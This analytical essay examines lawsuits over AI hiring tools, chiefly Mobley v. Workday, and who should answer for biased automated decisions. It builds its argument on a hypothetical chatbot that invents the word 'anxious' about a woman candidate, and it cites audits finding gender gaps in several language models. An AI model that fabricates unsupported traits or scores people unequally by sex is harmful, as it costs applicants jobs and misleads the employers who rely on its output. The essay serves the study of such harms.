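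Workday gave the figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications, which reports of the case often mention, when it argued that the collective would be too large. The figure covers all applications that employers rejected through Workday's software, whether or not its AI scored them, and one person may have sent hundreds. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective.

On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law. Workday had argued that the law didn't cover out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin answered that Workday had allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs of disability, including gaps in employment history, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants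 on procedural grounds.

By early July Lin had also refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age law, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* case page reports. In other cases, the federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that applicants can't, so the federal age claim could still fail on appeal.

The plaintiffs then sought to turn the case into a class action, as BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Even if the plaintiffs win that hearing, they will still have to prove discrimination.

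### How a vendor can count as an employer

Federal employment discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday wasn't the company offering Mobley a job. The agency theory makes it liable in four steps:

1. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Federal appeals courts have treated an outside company as an agent when an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it. In one case, the company administered retirement benefits and used life-expectancy tables that gave men higher payments.
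3. Deciding whom to reject and whom to interview is a traditional function of employers.
4. Mobley alleges that Workday's customers delegate this function to its software, which recommends some candidates and rejects others.

Lin held that it makes no difference whether the agent does the work with software or with people. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the law by replacing an outside recruiter with a program that made the same decisions.

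Most software companies still wouldn't be agents. Lin gives the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't liable, because the employer chose the rule and the software only carried it out.

Workday argued that an earlier appeals court ruling, *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, barred separate suits against agents. Lin replied that *Miller* protected individual supervisors, who have limited money and whom their employer can control. She asked Workday to consider a vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know, so it couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

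Lin rejected a different theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley found the vacancies himself and didn't plausibly allege that Workday finds candidates for employers. The EEOC had supported both theories in a 2024 brief, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. The EEOC has since withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the agent theory survives because it relies on the wording of the statute and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", not on the EEOC's views. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have also defined "agent" to include companies that perform an employer's functions through automated systems.

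Lin's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court has reviewed it. Chang's essay argues for the theory, so it isn't a neutral forecast of how other courts will rule.

### What the tools do, and who decides

The November filings discuss three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job advert with those in an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might want to consider. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, a company that Workday bought in 2024.

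In an earlier complaint, Mobley also challenged Workday's Assessment Connector. He alleged that it can learn that an employer disfavours a protected group and then recommend fewer of that group's members. He linked the connector to pymetrics, the company whose game-based tests Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI.

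Workday's tools may not use LLMs. Workday described its scoring as matching résumé keywords to an employer's requirements, according to WSJ's *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots*. The 2025 order mentions AI and machine learning but not language models, and the period it covers began two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2026 audits of language models are therefore not evidence about these tools.

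In its November filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each customer enables and configures features, and that the customer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. The company says a court would therefore have to examine each job separately to determine whether Workday acted as an agent.

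The plaintiffs' March 2026 complaint, which Chang quotes, instead alleges that Workday exercises "delegated authority over the hiring process" by screening, ranking and filtering applicants, and that employers rely on the results. Mobley's February 2024 complaint quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Mobley also says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection within an hour.

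A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation but doesn't show what kind. An employer might have set the software to reject everyone without a work permit. Under Lin's spreadsheet example, Workday wouldn't be liable for applying that rule.

Workday's emphasis on its customers' control could also help the plaintiffs. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. Chang argues that employers have enough control over Workday, even though they can't inspect its scoring rules, because they can switch features off, overrule results or cancel the contract. If Workday proves that its customers have this power, the plaintiffs will find it easier to argue that Workday is the customers' agent, but harder to show that it took part in the decision.

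Chang thinks that when recruiters have the final say, whether the vendor counts as an agent depends on how often they depart from the tool's recommendation. Studies of human review would then be relevant. Participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues mostly followed biased advice, which would support treating the vendor as an agent, but the Danish recruiters at Jobindex corrected much of their tool's imbalance.

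### What the plaintiffs must prove

To establish a disparate impact claim, the plaintiffs must show that there is a significant disparity and that a specific practice caused it. This requires data that they don't have or that Workday disputes.

| What they need to know | Where the answer might come from | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI scored | Workday's records of scores and customers' settings | Workday says there is no evidence that it scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 |
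| Which feature scored them | The same records | Workday says two companies built the three features and trained them on different data |
| How old the applicants were | Graduation years and early jobs | The data from Workday contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age |
| Whether scores changed decisions | Scores matched with employers' decisions | The expert declined to give an opinion on causation |

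Mobley's rejections helped his case survive Workday's motion to dismiss, but they would be weak evidence on their own at trial. If each application independently had a 5% chance of success, he would be rejected 100 times in a row only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the chance were 2%, this would happen 13% of the time. A 2% success rate is plausible for popular jobs, which can attract thousands of applications.

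Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This shows that a rejection is poor evidence of AI scoring, but not that the features had no effect, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used.

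A better comparison would include everyone who applied. Suppose employers that don't use the feature interview 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, while employers that use it interview 10% and 6%. The feature might account for 2 points of the 4-point gap, but the other 2 appear without it. This comparison would still assume that the two groups of employers and their applicants were otherwise similar.

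Workday may already have some of the relevant evidence. It says it tests its products rigorously, but Law360 reported on 1 June 2026 that a judge had ruled that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data. Workday's public *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* includes results for one feature. An outside firm, Secretariat, did that analysis at Workday's request, so the plaintiffs didn't choose the data or the method.

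Workday says publicly that its technology considers only qualifications, not traits such as race or age. If true, this would be a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against one of disparate impact, which concerns neutral criteria such as a penalty for career breaks.

### What a correspondence audit could add

A correspondence audit could help test causation. With access to the tool, an expert could submit the same application with different signs of age and see whether the score changed. The expert would choose the ages, so it wouldn't matter that Workday's data lack them. Testing the tool directly would also separate its effect from the recruiters' decisions, which an audit that sent invented applications to employers would not do.

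Age is harder to vary on a résumé than a name, however. A 55-year-old who lists the same two jobs as a 30-year-old appears to have decades missing, while a 55-year-old who lists a full career has more experience than the 30-year-old. An auditor would need several versions of the résumé to distinguish a penalty for age from a penalty for gaps or for being overqualified.

The audit couldn't show that the tool had scored a particular plaintiff, or how many real applicants it had harmed. It would also have to use the versions and settings that employers used at the time, which may no longer exist. Even if the tool scored older applicants lower, the plaintiffs would need data on real applicants to show that those scores led to significantly fewer interviews. Lower scores also wouldn't prove that Workday intended to discriminate.

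### The employer's own liability

Employers remain liable for their own hiring even if the vendor is also liable. Lin cites a Supreme Court statement that an employer can't avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory programme. Sellers reports a lawyer's advice that employers check vendors' tools even when the vendors advertise them as unbiased.

An employer can still be liable for a screening tool's bias even if it corrects for that bias later in the hiring process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that workers could challenge a discriminatory test even though the employer's final selections were balanced. An employer whose tool unfairly screens out women therefore can't defend itself merely by pointing out that its recruiters later hired enough other women.

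Applicants still have good reason to sue the vendor, because they can challenge one tool in a single case instead of suing hundreds of employers. Vendors and employers can divide the cost of liability in their contracts. Chang argues that this makes vendor liability manageable, and notes that staffing agencies have operated under similar rules for decades.

### Suing Eightfold over credit-reporting law

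In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, job applicants sued another vendor under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. Neither law requires them to prove that the vendor's tool was biased. Besides credit reporting, the federal act regulates companies that compile reports about people for employers, and it gives those people the right to see the information and dispute errors.

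Chang suggests that the plaintiffs chose this approach because Eightfold recommends candidates to recruiters and doesn't reject anyone automatically, which makes it harder to call the company an agent. The plaintiffs would instead have to show that Eightfold's assessments count as reports under these laws and that the company didn't follow the rules for such reports.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could learn what information a vendor holds about them and correct it. As with Colorado's new law, that wouldn't show whether the tool is biased. Chang's September 2026 essay cites the complaint but no ruling on it.

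### When the model disfavours men or white applicants

Most current models slightly favour women in hiring tests, and some favour Black applicants, so a man or a white applicant might also sue. The Supreme Court made such suits easier in June 2025 with *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said the department had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. A gay woman got the promotion, and a gay man got Ames's old job.

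Lower courts had required Ames to give extra evidence, because she belonged to a majority group, that the department was the unusual kind of employer that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII protects every individual equally. The Court didn't decide whether the department had discriminated against her, and the case didn't involve software.

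After *Ames*, an employer can't defend a tool that favours women by arguing that men must meet a higher standard of proof. But a man would still have to connect the tool's bias to his own rejection. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, advancing about 28% of women and 22% of men. It rejected about 780 of every 1,000 men, and about 60 of those would have advanced if it had advanced men at the same rate as women. That is about 8% of the rejected men, far too few to show that any one of them probably lost an interview because of his sex.

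He could make a stronger case by having an expert run his own application through the tool under a woman's name. If the version with the woman's name repeatedly passed and the original repeatedly failed, the court would have evidence about his rejection, not just the average man's. Depending on the claim, he might also have to show that the employer or vendor intended the difference.

### Whether any case has reached a model developer

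No plaintiff in a hiring case appears to have sued the developer of an underlying language model. Workday is the defendant in *Mobley* as the vendor of the screening software, and the plaintiffs in *Kistler* sued Eightfold over its own product.

Chang argues that a company that releases a model's weights isn't an agent of an employer that downloads and uses them, because the employer hasn't delegated anything to it. This argument doesn't settle whether a developer is an agent when a vendor pays to use its model, such as GPT or Claude, and sells employers a screening tool built on it. The developer might say that it never agreed to screen anyone for those employers, and a plaintiff might reply that the developer's model produced the scores.

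In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in which ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about the radio host Mark Walters. The journalist had written the prompt and recognised the error within about 90 minutes. Chang compares the journalist to someone who uses a tool but still makes the decision, whereas an employer that lets software reject applicants has handed the decision over. The defamation ruling offers limited guidance on screening tools, because the court didn't have to decide who is liable when a vendor's product turns a model's output into a rejection.

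## Who ought to answer for a biased decision?

Courts decide only the claims people bring against companies the law allows them to sue. The question of who ought to answer for a biased decision is broader, and it arises even when nobody broke a law.

Suppose the engineer with the two-year gap gets an interview. The hiring manager then pastes his interview notes into a general chatbot and asks it to describe her as a candidate. His employer bought the chatbot as an office assistant from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. The chatbot writes that she is capable but anxious. Nothing in the notes supports "anxious", and the same notes with a man's name produce "capable and calm". The manager copies the description into her file. Two directors read it, doubt that she could cope with a senior post, and choose someone else.

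The case is imaginary, but the chatbot's part in it is plausible, because several models rated women as more emotional than men in the HEXACO audit. We will assume for now that she lost the job because of the word "anxious", though in practice that would be hard to prove.

### Accountability, blame and compensation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum (a person or body such as a superior, a court or an audit office). The actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies the same definition to machine learning.

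By this definition, publishing information isn't enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. An employer that posts a bias audit on its website is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone, such as a regulator, can question it about the audit and impose consequences for a bad answer. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and needn't follow every time, but they have to be possible. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this arrangement from accountability as a virtue, a general willingness to behave responsibly, which a developer could have without having to answer to any forum.

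Cooper and colleagues use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. Liability here means a duty to compensate the victim, which the law sometimes imposes even on people who were not at fault.

The engineer's employer might owe her money even if its managers had taken every reasonable precaution. Her manager might deserve blame for carelessness but never pay anything. The developer might owe an explanation of how it tested the model, even if it did nothing wrong.

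### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. One cause was the "problem of many hands", a phrase Dennis Thompson had used earlier about public officials. When many people contribute to a harm, the people who most directly caused it may not be the ones who made the important decisions. In a software company, no one person makes every choice, and different teams write different parts of a program. The program also relies on other companies' software, and sometimes on hardware that can fail too.

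Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes it harder to assign responsibility, because companies now reuse whole trained models as well as pieces of code. A developer designs a model for many purposes, and someone else applies it to a specific one. If the developer never made clear what the model was suitable for, the developer may share the blame for a bad use.

Nobody in the engineer's case decided that the chatbot should call women anxious. The developer's staff collected ordinary text, the developer's raters may have preferred vivid descriptions to cautious ones, and the vendor's engineers wrote a prompt to produce helpful summaries. The manager wanted to save time, and the directors trusted the file.

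Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, start with whoever is in charge, hold any member responsible for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last the fairest, and thinks it is rarely fair to blame any member for everything. But holding the organisation to account has a practical advantage for outsiders. The engineer can demand an explanation from the employer without first finding out whether the manager, the directors or the purchasing department made the mistake.

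That works within one organisation, but this case involves three. Cooper and colleagues argue that tracing a harm through reused models is a solvable technical problem, and that in principle every contributor could be accountable. Having more contributors makes it harder to get an explanation, but doesn't justify any of them refusing to give one.

Nissenbaum also warned that companies dismiss errors as inevitable "bugs". Statistical software makes this excuse more believable. If a company promises that its tumour detector is 94% accurate and it is, the company can describe every missed tumour as an expected error. Cooper and colleagues accuse Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, of making a similar excuse when it answered the charge of racial bias by pointing out that different measures of fairness are incompatible. This is a little harsh, since the incompatibility is real, but people at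 the company still chose which measure COMPAS would satisfy, and they could explain why.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes the more radical claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.

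The operating instructions for an ordinary product, whether written or understood, transfer control from the manufacturer to the user by letting the user predict what the product will do. If someone uses a candle as intended and burns down the house, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects candles to explode.

Matthias argues that when a machine learns, there may be no one who is responsible for the harm it causes. In one example, a lift in an office tower adjusts itself to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which loses the company money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building had programmed it. Since such a machine learns by trial and error, its makers have to allow some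 errors. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

The engineer's case fits this argument poorly. A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so the developer can test the same model that the manager uses. Both the developer and the vendor could have found out that the model tends to describe women as anxious, even though neither could have predicted what it would write about this engineer.

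Matthias anticipates this kind of answer and rejects it, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help to decide who is responsible for the one that got stuck. That is reasonable for lifts, where each delay is a separate accident, but in discrimination the pattern is a large part of the wrong. A developer that knows its model calls women anxious more often than men with the same record knows what kind of harm to expect and which group will suffer it, even if it can't name the victims. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings about its dangers.

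Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the problem is an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap. One of Kiener's examples, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through pure bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling to shrug and drive on. The family can demand to know what happened and whether the driver took care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and gives two conditions that are together enough for it:

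1. The person caused the harm.
2. The person had a duty to guard against harms of that kind.

If software drives the lorry, the programmers, testers, compliance staff, dashboard designers and user could all be answerable. By the same reasoning, the developer, vendor, employer and manager would all be answerable to the engineer, provided each had a duty to guard against sex discrimination.

Kiener closes the gap partly by using a weaker standard. Matthias asks whom society can fairly blame or make liable, while Kiener asks who owes an explanation, which a careful developer could owe without deserving any blame. Kiener also accepts that having so many answerable people is difficult in practice, since each can point to the others. *Uncovering the gap* reaches the related conclusion that gaps attributed to AI are either cases of many hands or questions about whether groups can be responsible.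 In the engineer's case, the necessary information was available, but no single company had all of it.

An organisation can also decide in advance who will answer. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, even after the harm has happened. An employer could name a director who will explain any decision that involved a chatbot. This would give the engineer someone to ask, though the appointment would be only symbolic if the director had no power over how managers used the chatbot.

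### The moral crumple zone

People often assign blame too quickly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. That person protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, even if they had little control over the system.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they thought it had too much water. But no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the plant's managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error.

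A similar thing happened in 2018, when a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. While driving, the software also switched off Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

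The employer could likewise discipline the engineer's manager for pasting the description and keep using the chatbot. AIhub adds that people near automated systems also correct them unnoticed, and that the technology gets the credit. If ten other managers had quietly deleted "anxious" from their candidates' descriptions, the employer would have had no record of it and might have thought the chatbot was reliable.

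However, unlike a plant operator during an emergency, the manager had time and could read the whole output. He needed no technical knowledge to ask why the chatbot had described her as anxious. Elish also acknowledges that the nearest person doesn't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its operators couldn't tell that anything was wrong, and the manufacturer was blamed. The manager had more information than those operators, so he deserves some of the blame. Elish's warning is a reason to keep investigating after finding his mistake.

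### Four parties and one file

The table compares what each party could have done about the engineer's description.

| | Could have known | Could have prevented it by | Gained | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That its model tends to describe women as anxious | Training the model not to assign traits without evidence | Fees from the vendor | The model, for every user |
| Vendor | The same, by testing its product | Making the chatbot cite the notes for each claim about a person | The employer's subscription | The product, for all its customers |
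| Employer | That managers were using the chatbot in hiring | Forbidding this, or checking the files | Staff time | The file, the decision and the engineer's loss |
| Manager | That the notes didn't mention anxiety | Deleting one word | A few minutes | The description, if he speaks up in time |

The argument for giving the developer the main duty is that one correction to the model reaches everyone who uses it. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, argues that problems are easier to find in a big company's software than in the behaviour of many individuals, and that the company is easier to pressure and the software easier to change. For example, retraining one model would be more realistic than retraining 20,000 managers who use it.

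The correction needed here is narrow, because a model could stop inventing anxiety and still repeat it when the notes report it. This weakens the usual reply that a developer can't foresee every use of a general model, and that a word that harms a job applicant may help a patient. A better reply is that public pressure works on faults the public can see, and nobody outside the company would have seen the engineer's file. The developer also can't change the file or give her the job.

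A vendor knows more about how people will use its product. A vendor that sells an office assistant to employers can expect some managers to ask the assistant about job candidates. The vendor might compare itself to the spreadsheet maker in Judge Lin's example, or say, as Workday does, that its customers make the decisions.

The comparison with a spreadsheet fails because the employer never had a rule about anxiety, and the judgement came from the chatbot. Cooper and colleagues also warn against making the customer a scapegoat by blaming them for misuse when the company left the proper use unclear. The vendor would have a better defence if it had only sold a writing tool and warned customers that the tool invents character traits, and a much weaker one if the product had a button marked "describe this candidate".

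The employer has the most direct relationship with the engineer. It received her application and made the decision, and only it can correct the file and consider her again. It also chose to let managers use the chatbot. But a small firm can't test a language model properly and has to rely on what the vendor tells it. If the employer alone had to answer, it might apologise and compensate her but leave the model unchanged for every other applicant.

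The manager was the last person who could easily have stopped the word from reaching the file. Someone who puts a statement about another person on record vouches for it, just as if they had copied it from a colleague's email. He also knew what had happened in the interview. But his employer may have encouraged him to use the chatbot and given him 40 candidates to write up in a day. He couldn't see that a man would have got a different description. Most participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment also followed biased advice.

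Cooper and colleagues ask whether an explanation is owed to everyone whom a biased model puts at risk or only to the person it harms. Both groups should get one, but mainly from different parties. The employer should answer to the engineer for the decision, and the manager should answer to the employer for his part in it. The developer and the vendor should answer for the pattern of bias to a body that can order changes, such as a regulator. At present the engineer has no obvious way to question the developer.

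### If the facts were different

If the developer's terms of use forbid using the model to assess job applicants, an employer that read the terms and ignored them bears more responsibility. The manager bears little more, because he probably never saw them. By Matthias's reasoning, instructions transfer control when they explain what to expect, and a manager learns nothing about the model's stereotypes from a ban buried in a contract. Cooper and colleagues list such terms among the ways software companies keep the benefits of ownership while refusing liability. Whether the ban relieves the developer of responsibility depends on what the developer does about violations. If it knows that many people use its model for hiring and does nothing to stop them, the ban mainly protects the developer.

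The exemption for general chatbots in Colorado's act already depends partly on such terms. The exemption makes sense for a developer that enforces its terms, but it will be too generous if a developer can qualify merely by including a sentence in a contract.

In another version, the vendor commissioned an audit, learned that the chatbot described women as anxious more often than men, and told customers that the chatbot had passed. Most of the blame then moves to the vendor, because it deliberately misled the employer about something the employer needed to know. The employer still has to answer to the engineer and correct the decision, but it has a good claim against the vendor for the cost. The manager's position hardly changes, because even a clean audit wouldn't have been evidence that this particular woman was anxious.

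The manager would deserve more of the blame if the employer had banned the use of chatbots in hiring and he had used one on his own phone. Even then, his share would depend partly on whether the employer had enforced the ban or only announced it.

### Dividing the cost

Suppose a court awards the engineer $60,000 and finds the employer responsible for half of the harm and the vendor and developer for a quarter each, but the vendor is bankrupt. There are two common ways to collect the money. If each company owes only its own share, she gets $45,000. If she can collect the full amount from any of them, she can get $60,000 from the employer, which can then recover $15,000 from the developer but loses the $15,000 that the vendor should have paid. The second method is fairer to her, because the employer chose the vendor and she didn't.

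Companies can also divide the cost in advance by contract, but this works best between companies of similar size, since a small employer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Colorado's new act will void some terms of this kind.

Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms that many people contribute to. Whoever is best placed to prevent the harm would be liable, even if nobody can show that they were at fault. This gives companies a strong reason to be careful, and victims no longer have to work out which contributor made the mistake.

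It is hard to decide who was best placed to prevent the bias, because the developer could have prevented the stereotype at the lowest cost, but the employer could most easily have kept it out of the engineer's file. Making the developer pay for every bad hiring decision would encourage employers to stop checking, while the developer would have little reason to retrain its model if the employer paid for everything. A sensible compromise would let the victim collect from the employer, which could then recover a share from the vendor or developer by showing that the bias came from the product.

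Even a fair division of the compensation is not full accountability, because a company can pay a settlement without ever explaining what happened. If three companies contributed to a biased decision, each can pay a third of the compensation, but each still has to explain its own part in full.

### Logs and reruns

None of this is workable if nobody can find out what the chatbot wrote. The employer should keep the manager's prompt, the chatbot's answer, the model's version and settings, and any changes the manager made before filing the description. Recording the changes would also show how often managers correct the chatbot.

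With this log, an auditor could submit the manager's notes again, 100 times with the engineer's name and 100 times with a man's. Suppose the word "anxious" appears in 62 of the descriptions of her and 9 of the descriptions of him. The share of her 62 that the change of name accounts for is at least:

(62 − 9) / 62 = 85%

It is therefore much more likely than not that the chatbot called her anxious because of her sex. This test gives far better evidence about one person than an average from a general audit does. It still wouldn't show that she lost the job because of that word, so the auditor would also need to know what the directors read and what reasons they wrote down at the time. The test requires the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep old versions available to auditors after withdrawing them from sale.

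### Auditors who can get in and speak freely

A company's own auditors can see its training data, test results and internal messages, and can find a problem before the product goes on sale. But they work for the company they are judging, and their managers may keep the report private. An outside auditor has more freedom to criticise but often can't see much. Cooper and colleagues report that vendors refuse access because they want to protect trade secrets.

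That is a weak reason to refuse the kind of test described here. An auditor who submits the same notes under two names needs only the model's answers, and learns nothing about its weights or how the developer trained it. Training data is a harder case, but an auditor can examine it under a duty of confidentiality, as financial auditors do with a company's accounts.

Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Even under New York's independence rules, a vendor can hire the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Clients can also keep the report to themselves, as some did in New York. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning the auditor, charging the vendor, and receiving the report when the vendor does.

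Cooper and colleagues recommend an audit at each stage of development, because a single check of the finished system may reveal a bias without showing where it came from. In the engineer's case, the developer would test the model, the vendor would test the chatbot with the vendor's prompt added, and the employer would test the chatbot as its managers use it. If "anxious" appeared only after the vendor added its prompt, the vendor would have to explain why.

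An auditor usually can't order changes. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and audit offices often can't either, but they can still be effective because they report to a parliament that can pressure ministers. An auditor of hiring software similarly needs to report to someone with power over the company.

### Documents that travel with the product

The developer should tell vendors which groups it tested for, how large the differences were and which uses it didn't test. The vendor should pass this on to employers, along with the test results for its own product. Employers should report complaints to the vendor, and the vendor should report them to the developer. If the engineer's employer finds the unsupported word and tells only the manager, the vendor will keep selling the same chatbot to everyone else.

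These documents also make it easier to judge fault. Once an industry has agreed on a standard of care, meaning what a careful company does, a forum can compare a company's records with it. A vendor that ran the expected tests and missed a rare problem has a reasonable defence, but one that never tested descriptions of people doesn't, and can't dismiss the result as a bug.

### Notice and appeal

Before the engineer could object to the description of her in her file, she would need to see it and know that a chatbot helped to write the file. A general notice that the employer "may use AI" wouldn't help her much. Colorado's new act might not help her either, because a vendor could argue that this chatbot only summarises information and is therefore exempt.

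She also needs someone to appeal to other than the manager who filed the description. A computer can process only the kinds of information its designers built it to receive (Blog of the APA, 2023), so running her file through the chatbot again wouldn't be an appeal. She might want to say that she led a team through a factory shutdown, or that she spoke quietly in the interview because she had a cold, and a person can weigh that against the word in the file.

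The appeal counts as accountability in Bovens's sense only if the reviewer can question the manager and change the outcome. If someone else has already started the job, the employer can still consider her for the next vacancy and compensate her for this one. The employer also has to delete every copy of the description, because a recruiter who later finds "anxious" in her file won't know that a chatbot made it up.
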